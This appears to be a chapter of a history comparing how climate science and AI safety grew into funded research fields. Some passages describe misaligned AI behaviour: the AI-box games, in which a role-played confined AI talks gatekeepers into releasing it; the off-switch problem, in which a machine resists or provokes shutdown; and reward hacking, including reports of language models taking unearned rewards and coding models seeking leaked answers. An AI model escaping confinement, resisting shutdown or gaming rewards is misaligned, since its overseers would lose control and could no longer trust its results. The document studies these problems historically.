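Governments paid for meteorology because farmers, airlines and generals needed forecasts, and some officials hoped to make rain or ruin an enemy's harvest. US federal spending on meteorological research grew sixfold between 1958 and 1967, adjusted for inflation. Some of the money went to a new National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose regular budget covered computer models of the climate.

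Climate models grew out of weather forecasting. A forecaster divides the atmosphere into boxes, measures the conditions in each, and uses the laws of physics to calculate what happens over the next few days. A climate modeller runs similar equations for much longer and studies the averages. Once such a program exists, doubling the carbon dioxide and running it again takes little extra effort. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked at a government weather laboratory, did this with a simplified model in 1967 and got about 2°C of warming.

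This arrangement was safe for the scientists. If global warming had turned out to be negligible, a paper on carbon in seawater would still have counted as good oceanography, and its author would still have had a job. In Frickel and Gross's terms, climate research drew its resources and recruits from neighbouring fields. ARPA was about as indulgent a sponsor as the Navy, but AI research on theorem-proving programs did not produce data on loss of control as a by-product.

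But nobody was in charge of climate research. Specialists in glaciers, sunspots and computer models might never have heard of one another, so they did not lobby together for money. In the mid-1960s the US government spent about $50 million a year on all meteorological research, and Weart estimates that climate change received a few per cent of it. A presidential panel complained in 1965 that "no agency or program is concerned with the average condition of our environment".

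### The Keeling curve

In the 1950s nobody knew whether the amount of carbon dioxide in the air was rising. Scandinavian scientists set up 15 measuring stations, but the readings fluctuated whenever the wind brought air from a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep, and one expert called the task "almost hopeless".

Charles David Keeling, a young chemist at the California Institute of Technology, built a more precise instrument and was surprised to keep measuring the same carbon dioxide concentration in remote places. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of earth science, then brought a large amount of temporary funding. Revelle hired Keeling at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Harry Wexler, a Weather Bureau official, found the money for infrared gas analysers that companies had developed for factories. Keeling put one in Antarctica and another on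 Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. He learned to recognise and exclude the spikes in the record caused by gas from the volcano's vents.

By 1960 Keeling had two full years of Antarctic data, enough to show that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was rising. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, a 1979 report for the White House by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, put the level at about 314 parts per million (ppm) in 1958 and 334 in 1979. By July 2026 it was 429 ppm at Mauna Loa, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Trends in CO2* page, more than a third higher than when Keeling started.

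The curve of carbon dioxide in the air settled the argument over whether the sea would absorb what people emitted. Between 1958 and 1979 people burned fuel containing 78 billion tonnes of carbon, and the amount in the air rose by 42 billion tonnes, or 54 per cent of that. People could read the curve without trusting a computer model, and because the measurements continued, anyone who doubted the trend could check again a year later. In 1968 Revelle showed the curve's first eight years to a Harvard class that included Al Gore, who was shocked and later became the field's main defender in Congress. AI researchers in 1970 had no comparable data to plot.

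However, Keeling's measurements of the gas did not show whether the world was warming. World temperatures had dipped slightly since the 1940s, and in the early 1970s some respectable scientists were more worried about an ice age.

### Nearly losing it

The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), also by Weart, describes how often the measurements almost stopped:

- **1958.** The money from the Geophysical Year was running out. Suess gave up about $10,000 meant for his own carbon-14 work, which he knew the Atomic Energy Commission would replace.
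- **1963–64.** Congress cut science budgets. Keeling had to abandon continuous monitoring in Antarctica, and staff at Mauna Loa heard that the observatory would probably close. In spring 1964 the analyser broke down, which left a gap in the curve.
- **1970–73.** Further cuts threatened the work until a unit of NOAA took over the observatory. Its budget had a heading for "inadvertent climate modification", and carbon dioxide went there for lack of a better place.
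- **1981.** The National Science Foundation had decided to end its support, and the new Reagan administration planned to end the Energy Department's as well. Gore held a hearing, the newspapers took an interest, and the administration backed down.

The dispute was over roughly $200,000 a year. Keeling was a difficult man who insisted on more precision than some officials wanted to pay for, but his main problem was that he kept making the same measurements. Officials at the science foundation wanted discoveries and told him they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. At one point they asked him to separate the research from the routine work so that another agency could pay for the routine work, but he did not reply.

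The problem outlived Keeling, who died in 2005. His son Ralph took over and had to ask the public for donations in 2013. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) warned that the country might lose both programmes that had kept the record. That July, Ralph Keeling argued in writing against President Trump's plan to cut the Mauna Loa observatory, as Monroe (2025) reported in *Opinion piece in The Economist on what is lost*. NOAA was still publishing its readings a year later.

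### From the 1965 report to the Charney number

Revelle and Keeling both worked on the carbon dioxide section of the 1965 report to President Johnson. The panel called the gas a possible pollutant and warned of "marked changes in climate" that no single country could control. It discussed spreading reflective particles over the sea to bounce sunlight back into space, at a cost of perhaps $500 million a year, but did not suggest burning less fuel. Carbon dioxide was one item on a long list of environmental problems, and the report brought Keeling only the bare minimum of funding for a few years.

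Droughts and famines in the early 1970s put climate in the newspapers, and scientists tried to use the attention to win a national climate programme. Legislation did not pass until 1978, and the office it created had only a few million dollars a year. The programme's benefits were too remote to attract more support. When a scientist briefing an official on a 1979 report said that problems might develop in fifty years, the official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine."

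Energy officials had more reason to care because the Carter administration wanted to replace imported oil with coal, which produces more carbon dioxide. David Slade, a manager at the new Department of Energy, wanted data before the government committed to coal. The department's budget for the subject was $1.5 million in 1977 and doubled three times by 1980, though some of that money was transferred from other agencies.

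In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the climate models were any good. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met eight colleagues for five days that July. They asked only what would happen if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, leaving aside how much fuel people would burn and how societies would cope. They answered that the world would probably warm by about 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C.

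Most of the uncertainty is about feedbacks. Doubling the gas traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, which would by itself warm the surface by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Suppose each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees, which in turn cause more. The total is then

1.2 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + ...) = 1.2 / (1 − *f*).

The total warming is 1.5°C if *f* is 0.2, 3°C if it is 0.6, and 4.5°C if it is 0.73. When *f* is high, a small error in it changes the total a lot, and nobody knew whether changes in clouds would raise or lower *f*.

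The range was less scientific than it looked. Manabe later recalled that Charney had subtracted half a degree from the lower of two main model results, about 2°C, and added half a degree to the higher, about 4°C. The range was still very useful. Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming, so anyone could now estimate the eventual warming from a given level of the gas. The global average in 2025 was 425.6 ppm, compared with about 280 ppm before industrialization. That is 0.6 of a doubling, so the central estimate of 3°C per doubling implies an eventual 1.8°C of warming from carbon dioxide alone.

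The number also gave people in different specialties something to improve. In their next assessment, the National Academies re-examined the same issues using newer research and kept the range. The US government made the role of clouds the top climate priority in its research plan for 1991. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013. Some sociologists have argued that scientists kept the range so long partly because policymakers had got used to it. In 2021 the panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, after combining studies of feedbacks with evidence from past climates.

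Charney's group also pointed out that the sea would absorb heat and might delay the warming by decades, so people might have no clear sign of it until a large change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

### What the drought changed in 1988

The government waited for a few years. A 1983 academy report found "reason for concern, but not panic" and recommended more research. In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria and were more worried. New calculations showed that methane and other gases together might add about as much warming as carbon dioxide. The equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide could therefore come as early as the 2030s, within many people's lifetimes. The scientists at Villach asked governments to start considering policies.

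In the summer of 1988, the United States had record heat and a drought so severe that barges could barely use the Mississippi. On 23 June James Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA, told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident that the world's warming was more than a chance fluctuation. Afterwards he told reporters that "the evidence is pretty strong that the greenhouse effect is here". He had given senators much the same message the previous November, but few people had noticed.

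The drought was a focusing event, a sudden, visible occurrence that draws public and official attention to a danger, whether or not the danger caused it. Hansen did not claim that global warming had caused this drought, and other scientists soon traced it mainly to unusual temperatures in the Pacific. But reporters and their readers made the connection themselves. Members of Congress introduced more climate bills that year than ever before, and George Bush, who was running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

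Much of this work was under way before the drought. NASA had brought scientists and agencies together in 1983 to agree on a common programme, and the White House had chartered a Committee on Earth Sciences in March 1987 to coordinate research. Four bills in 1987 mentioned global warming by name. The World Meteorological Organization had also begun planning an intergovernmental assessment that year. This became the IPCC, which first met in November 1988, so the drought can have done little more than speed up its creation.

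American officials who doubted the danger helped to create the IPCC. They distrusted independent groups of scientists like the one at Villach, and wanted governments to supervise the next assessment. They also expected it to take a long time. Those who were worried accepted this because they thought conclusions that governments had approved would be harder to ignore.

### The budget before and after

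The official figures seem to show that US spending on global change research rose almost eightfold in two years. The Committee on Earth Sciences' *Our Changing Planet*, which accompanied the January 1989 budget, gives $133.9 million for fiscal 1989, a year that the administration had mostly planned before the drought. The next year's edition of the Committee on Earth Sciences' *Our Changing Planet* asks for more than $1 billion. A footnote explains that much of the increase came from NASA programmes that already existed and that officials had moved into the total. Subtracting NASA's share from each figure gives a better idea of what happened:

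| Fiscal year | Whole programme | Without NASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $133.9 million | $119.4 million |
| 1990, first request | $190.5 million | $169.0 million |
| 1990, after relabelling | $659.3 million | $170.7 million |
| 1991, request | $1,034.1 million | $373.1 million |

Outside NASA, the 1991 request was about three times the 1989 budget. According to Pennisi's *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF*, an official at the National Science Foundation said the increase requested for 1991 was new money. Congress made the programme permanent in 1990, and its budget reached $1.8 billion by 1995.

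The droughts of the early 1970s led to a weak office and a few million dollars for climate scientists. By 1988 they had thirty years of Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements, an estimate they agreed on, and a committee already drafting a budget, so politicians who wanted to be seen doing something had a programme to pay for.

### Research without action

Climate science has been a great success as a research field. The IPCC's reports draw on the work of thousands of scientists, and their main conclusions have held up well. But carbon dioxide has kept rising, and its growth has sped up from about 1.6 ppm a year in the 1980s to 2.5 ppm a year from 2016 to 2025, according to NOAA figures in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026). In 2025 the extra heating from long-lived greenhouse gases was 56 per cent greater than in 1990, the year of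 the IPCC's first report.

Companies that sold or burned fossil fuels paid for a campaign against the findings. Dozens of large corporations funded the Global Climate Coalition, which ran advertisements, lobbied officials, and sent journalists material that made the science look unsettled. From about 1990, Republicans repeatedly brought the same half-dozen or so dissenting scientists to congressional hearings. The coalition's technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", but the coalition continued to stress the doubts in public. In 1997, before governments agreed at Kyoto to limit emissions, the Senate voted 95 to 0 to reject any treaty that set no limits for developing countries.

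Attacks on climate science sometimes hurt the research. In 1981 the Energy Department withdrew money it had promised Hansen after one of his papers reached the front page of *The New York Times*, and he had to lay off five people. But after 1988, doubt about the science often helped research funding. A leaked White House memorandum recommended answering public concern by raising "the many uncertainties", and a government that stressed those uncertainties could hardly oppose research into them. Weart quotes an observer who thought this suited everyone, "justifying increased research funding while delaying policy decisions".

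It is hard to say how much faster governments would have acted without the campaign. Emissions also grew in countries where almost no politicians disputed the science, and voters everywhere dislike expensive fuel. The treaty to protect the ozone layer suggests that cost mattered a lot. Chemical companies had disputed the ozone science too, but by the time governments signed the treaty in 1987, the companies had found that they could sell substitutes at a profit. Oil and coal companies had no such substitute to sell in 1988.

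## What had changed by the time a field formed?

Climate scientists built their field inside existing sciences, mostly with government money. AI safety began outside AI research, among people who met on the internet, and a few private donors paid for it. AI researchers joined in large numbers only about fifteen years later. If the early warnings failed to produce a field because some condition was missing, that condition should have appeared at some point as the field formed.

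### Outsiders and private donors, 1991–2013

In 1991 a group of transhumanists who called themselves extropians started an email list. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Members of the list discussed cryonics, Drexler's assemblers, digital money and machines smarter than people, and after 1993 they also discussed Vinge's essay. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then a self-taught teenager.

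A mailing list needed no grant. People in different countries could argue on it every evening for almost nothing, whereas Michie had to find money and a free week to bring ten busy people to Lake Como, and failed three times to bring them to Greece. Most people on the list had no career in AI, so they had no grants or reputation in the discipline to protect. They also had little contact with anyone who built AI systems, and most were more excited than afraid.

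Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's stated purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when it turned from building such a machine to studying the danger. In 2005, Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which studied advanced AI from early on. The first money meant for safety therefore came between 49 and 54 years after Turing's 1951 talk.

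Yudkowsky tried to test Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. In two typed conversations in 2002, he played a confined machine, and a different volunteer each time, sure they could resist, played the gatekeeper. Both volunteers let the machine out, and so did a third in 2005, but Yudkowsky lost two later games. The players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else could learn how he won or build on the result.

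The institute's main donors became Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. By the early 2010s it was spending roughly $1 million a year, enough for perhaps ten people. All the organisations working on the subject together probably spent no more than a few million a year.

Bostrom's FHI gave the subject a place at a university. It studied several threats to humanity, so a philosopher could work there without staking a career on AI. In 2003 Bostrom had described a problem like that of Wiener's bottle factory, but with a far more capable machine. Its only goal is to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Limiting the goal to a million paperclips does not obviously help, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly and may use every available resource to recount them.

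Researchers at MIRI also worked on Good's problem of the off switch. Burden and colleagues summarise a paper by Nate Soares and others which found that no reward for being switched off gives the right behaviour. Suppose a machine expects to earn 10 points by doing its job, and its designers award it *s* points if someone switches it off:

- If *s* is less than 10, the machine has a reason to stop people reaching the switch.
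- If *s* is more than 10, it has a reason to provoke them into using it.
- If *s* is exactly 10, it has a reason to gamble. Take a bet that pays 16 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The machine would normally refuse, because the bet is worth only 8. But if it can get itself switched off whenever the bet fails, the bet is worth half of 16 plus half of 10, or 13.

(The numbers are invented.) A student in 1972 had all the mathematics needed for this research. The difference forty years later was that someone was paid to do it.

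The field drew recruits from blogs and online forums. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and then for LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. Some readers became donors, volunteers and eventually researchers. *Transformer* reports that many prominent researchers say his essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction influenced their decision to join the field.

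Established scientists were skeptical. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Nine years later, Rees and Tallinn helped found a Cambridge centre to study such risks. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics had been as wary of the field as people are of a stranger trying to convert them.

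### The AI researchers' panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the main American association of AI researchers (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's description of the panel's task included the prospect that machines would "surpass human intelligence in a variety of ways". Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, list 25 members, including Oren Etzioni, who had helped to write the 1994 paper on a First Law for software, and Milind Tambe, who had helped to write the 2001 response to it.

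The members talked for several months by telephone and email, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "large-scale loss of control". The panel suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". But the members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted work on defining an intelligence explosion better, which fits a little awkwardly with reassuring the public that one was unlikely.

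Horvitz and Selman admitted that they had chosen Asilomar partly for its symbolism, but said the parallel went no further. The biologists who had met there earlier had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI researchers called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". That was a fair description in 2009. Other parts of the report remain relevant. It recommended research on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on malicious software that learns about its victims, which criminals had not yet used.

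This panel had the association's backing, more than twice as many members as Michie's meeting, and months to work in. Yet it produced no dedicated funding for the study of lost control, so an organised discussion among leading AI researchers was evidently not enough. Its one lasting result was a series of studies at Stanford, which Horvitz later set up and which should run for a century. Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces the series to the panel. According to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, the first report, published in 2016, still found "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat to humankind.

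### A book, an insider and $10 million

Progress in AI soon picked up. In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. The London company DeepMind then built a program that learned to play Atari games from the pictures on the screen. Google bought the company in January 2014.

That July Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which collected the arguments about machines far more capable than people. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Bostrom had made the paperclip argument in a philosophy paper eleven years earlier, but hardly any AI researchers had noticed. A popular book reaches more people than a paper, and in 2014 its readers had also just seen machines learn things nobody had programmed into them.

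Stuart Russell gave the warning credibility among AI researchers. He had co-written the standard AI textbook, whose first edition in 1995 asked what would happen if AI succeeded. That passage reached a generation of students but started no research programme. From 2014 Russell campaigned in public, arguing that AI researchers measured success by how well a machine achieved the objective they gave it, and had no method for making sure that the objective was right. In 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that "we still have not solved it".

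Frickel and Gross would expect a movement to begin when a high-status insider has a complaint of this kind. However, Russell joined a movement that people with little status had begun fourteen years earlier, so his example fits the theory better as an account of how movements grow than of how they begin.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept journalists out. Afterwards they published an open letter that thousands of people signed, including Horvitz. It called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and hardly mentioned machines taking over, so a researcher could sign it without believing in an intelligence explosion. An attached list of research priorities covered jobs, law, security and verification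 as well as control, and named the AAAI panel as a forerunner.

Within days Musk promised the institute $10 million. It invited proposals, received nearly 300, and in July gave about $7 million to 37 teams, of which $1.2 million came from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre that Bostrom was to lead. Others went to ordinary computer science departments. Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who had sat on the sceptical AAAI panel, received money. So did Daniel Weld, for research on planning programs that take ethics into account. He and Etzioni had called for such research in the First Law paper 21 years earlier.

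Nobody in the 1970s is known to have asked for more than a few thousand pounds to study this danger, but 300 teams applied within months once funding was offered. Some had surely reworded projects they already had in mind, as researchers do for any new grant, but a lack of willing researchers could not have been much of an obstacle by 2015.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended harm from badly designed AI systems, and said that people could discuss these usefully without bringing in superintelligent machines. Most of their examples involved an office-cleaning robot.

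The paper's five problems were less new than they looked. People had described a version of each one decades before:

| Problem | The cleaning robot | An earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Weld and Etzioni's robot, which leaves a steamroller on a highway (1994) |
| Reward hacking | Covers a mess so that it cannot see it | McCarthy's machine, which controls the person with the reward button (1972) |
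| Scalable oversight | Has to tell rubbish from lost property without asking about every item | Wiener's operator, who cannot check a fast machine in time (1960) |
| Safe exploration | Experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket | Wiener's military machine, which cannot learn from real nuclear wars (1960) |
| Distributional shift | Uses habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Neisser's point that a computer is dependable only in situations its programmer foresaw (1960s) |

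The paper added a way to study each problem by experiment. For each problem, it reviewed related work that machine learning researchers already knew, suggested approaches, and described a small test. For example, designers might discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty for every change the robot makes to its surroundings. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for cleaning a floor by the direct route, which breaks a vase, and 9 points by a slower route that doesn't. The clean floor counts as 4 units of change and the broken vase as 1 more. If the penalty is *c* points per unit, the direct route scores 10 − 5*c* and the slower route 9 − 4*c*. The robot takes the slower route only when *c* is between 1 and 2.25. Below that range it breaks the vase, and above it the robot scores higher by leaving the floor dirty, which earns 0 points.

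Unlike Weld and Etzioni's method, this one doesn't need someone to list the vase in advance. Its weakness is that somebody still has to decide how to measure change. A student could propose a better measure, try it on a simulated robot and submit a paper within a year. Reviewers would judge the paper as machine learning, whatever they thought about machines taking over.

Researchers could also study learning programs that surprised them, which nobody could do in 1972. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained on a boat racing game. Players scored by hitting targets along the course, and the program found a cheat that nobody had deliberately put in the game. It circled indefinitely in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human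 players.

The new description made the risk to humanity's existence less visible. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed this risk at length. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) makes almost the opposite complaint, that inquiry in AI safety "remains limited to catastrophic risk evaluation". The two complaints can both be right, because many people entered the field out of fear of catastrophe but wrote papers about vases and video games because those were the papers they could publish.

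Something similar had happened in nanotechnology, where toxicologists received funding and the study of self-copying machines did not. Testing sunscreen teaches a toxicologist nothing about such machines, but a researcher who asks why a video-game program circles a lagoon is studying a weak version of the fault McCarthy described. Even so, a remedy that works on the game may well fail on a machine that understands why people want to correct it.

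### What the order of events can settle

Some explanations don't fit the dates. Donors paid people to work on the danger for about twelve years before deep learning succeeded, so the work could begin without an impressive machine. It also began without an accident or the approval of leading AI researchers. DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished many people in AI when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. But this was fourteen months after Musk's gift, so it can only have helped a process that was already under way. Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 had not set off a comparable process.

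The dates also suggest that the outsiders would have remained few if nothing else had changed. After fifteen years of donations, perhaps 30 people were working on the risk to humanity's existence. Even the events of 2014 to 2016 did not immediately bring in many more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 69 technical groups, of which 10 had opened by the end of 2016 and 53 opened in 2021 or later, though the list may omit small groups that closed early. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 probably explains much of the later growth, but it came too late to explain the field's founding.

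The causes are impossible to separate by the order of events, because working neural networks, Google's purchase of DeepMind, Bostrom's book, Russell's campaign, Musk's money and a list of publishable problems all arrived within about four years, from 2012 to 2016. Musk might have given nothing if AI had still been disappointing, and even the best list of problems might have been neglected, as Weld and Etzioni's was, if nobody had been hiring. Faster and cheaper computing was also a common cause of several of these changes. It helped make the donors rich, brought the recruits together online, and let neural networks work.

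It is not clear that AI researchers had become more worried. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In Michie's 1972 poll, nearly half of respondents called the risk of a takeover substantial or overwhelming. The questions differ too much for a real comparison, but the results give no sign that the earlier generation lacked concern.

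The first group did supply people and arguments to the second, and individual careers are better evidence of this than the dates. Bostrom went from the mailing list to the Oxford institute to the book. Tallinn funded the early organisations, then helped to found the organisation that held the Puerto Rico conference. Paul Christiano, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others, had been writing about how to control advanced AI for several years and had worked with MIRI.

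The philosopher Émile Torres belonged to this movement for ten years before becoming one of its fiercest critics. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast transcript, Torres says that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also grew out of the movement, and that without its ideas "we almost certainly would not be talking about" human-level AI. The first claim has a lot of truth in it. DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg knew these circles well, and Thiel was an early investor. If so, some of the people who gave the warning also helped bring about the progress that made others believe it. The second claim goes too far, because Simon, Minsky and McCarthy talked about human-level machines long before the extropian mailing list existed.

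### A field with its own culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the field in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was pouring money into it. (His company collapsed that November, and a court later convicted him of fraud.) They described a close community that produces its own knowledge and its own new members, and they looked at four of its practices. Each of these supplied something that Michie had gone without:

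- **Web forums and career advice.** Forums let people publish within hours, and advisers told students which skills to learn and where to apply. Michie had no supply of recruits.
- **Forecasting.** People estimated, and often bet on, when advanced AI would arrive. McCarthy's guess had been five to five hundred years, which gave nobody a reason to hurry.
- **Research papers.** The community had problems in common and cited one another's work, though much of it never went through peer review.
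- **Prizes.** A competition could pay strangers to spend a month on a question without anyone having to hire them.

Ahmed admires the results in a way. In a talk that Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society summarised in *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, she credited the community's shared beliefs with making it so effective at building a field. In *Episode 101* of another podcast, Overthink, she said that many of its members came from computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy and had read Bostrom and a handful of authors from effective altruism. A group whose members read the same few books may also share those books' blind spots. She told Hendrix that professors accepted grants without looking into the ideas behind the money, and that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people not mention a project's links to effective altruism.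 She thinks "manufactured urgency" about speculative dangers takes lawmakers' time away from harms they could reduce now.

One reply is that outsiders exaggerate how much people in the field agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field and found more opposition to its standard views than expected. This partly answers the charge of uniformity, but all 17 were already insiders, and Ahmed's main concern was people who are never listened to.

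Others defend insularity as a way of saving time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and that as much happens at the frontier of AI in that time as happens elsewhere in three years. Small new fields are often cliquish, and for more than a decade few academics wanted to join this one. But the same article describes language researchers complaining that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they don't read the older literature, which wastes time too. (Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, is also Transformer's main funder.)

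Some researchers have accepted the criticism and tried to act on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and document their claims so that strangers can check them. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that the field's own mathematics supports wider participation, because if a machine will pursue whatever goals its designers wrote down, it matters a great deal whose wishes they left out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to include work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and to judge every project on its merits.

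The complaint that the work is speculative has weakened since 2024, because Çağatan and Zhao found that language models now take unearned rewards in tests, and Gui found that coding models look for leaked answers. The complaint that the work is narrow still has force, because a few donors decide so much of which work gets done.

### How big is it now?

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 count. He based the estimates on staff pages, LinkedIn and his own judgement, and they are probably low. One reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that he might be missing a third to a half of the people, which would put the true total between 1,650 and 2,200. That is still small next to the industry, and Olson (2026),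 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

For money, the fullest list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 grant-makers. The figures are in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
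| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Six others | 17 | 98 |
| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** |

The sums are too high because some grants pass through two funders and are counted twice, and because some of the money went to other causes. Coefficient put its own 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $351 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). But the list leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own staff. The 2026 column is a forecast. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had not published a list of its grants in this area by November.

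Funding has grown enormously since 2015, even allowing for large errors in the figures. One research organisation raised three times as much in 2025 as Musk had promised to the whole field, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But about 70 per cent of the 2025 money in Manifund's list came from Coefficient, which is funded mainly by one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also provided nearly half of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026.

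Governments got involved late. In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had talked about thinking machines, and 28 countries signed a declaration. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and the European Union opened an AI Office in 2024. McAleese estimated that these three bodies had 135 people working on safety in 2025, about 12 per cent of his total, and more than half of them were in Britain. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, runs a research fund of over £27 million, with contributions from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

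Meanwhile the two oldest organisations have closed or left technical research. Oxford shut FHI in April 2024. MIRI, which began in 2000 with a plan to build a superintelligent machine, now works mainly on persuading governments. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train AI above a set amount of computing.

They presented the proposal in 2026 at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024 with Russell among its leaders. As recently as 2021, the field had no independent conference and relied on workshops at larger AI meetings. The new association closely resembles the one Good asked for in 1970. It has members, meetings and proceedings, which AAAI publishes. McAleese's table lists its staff as three people.
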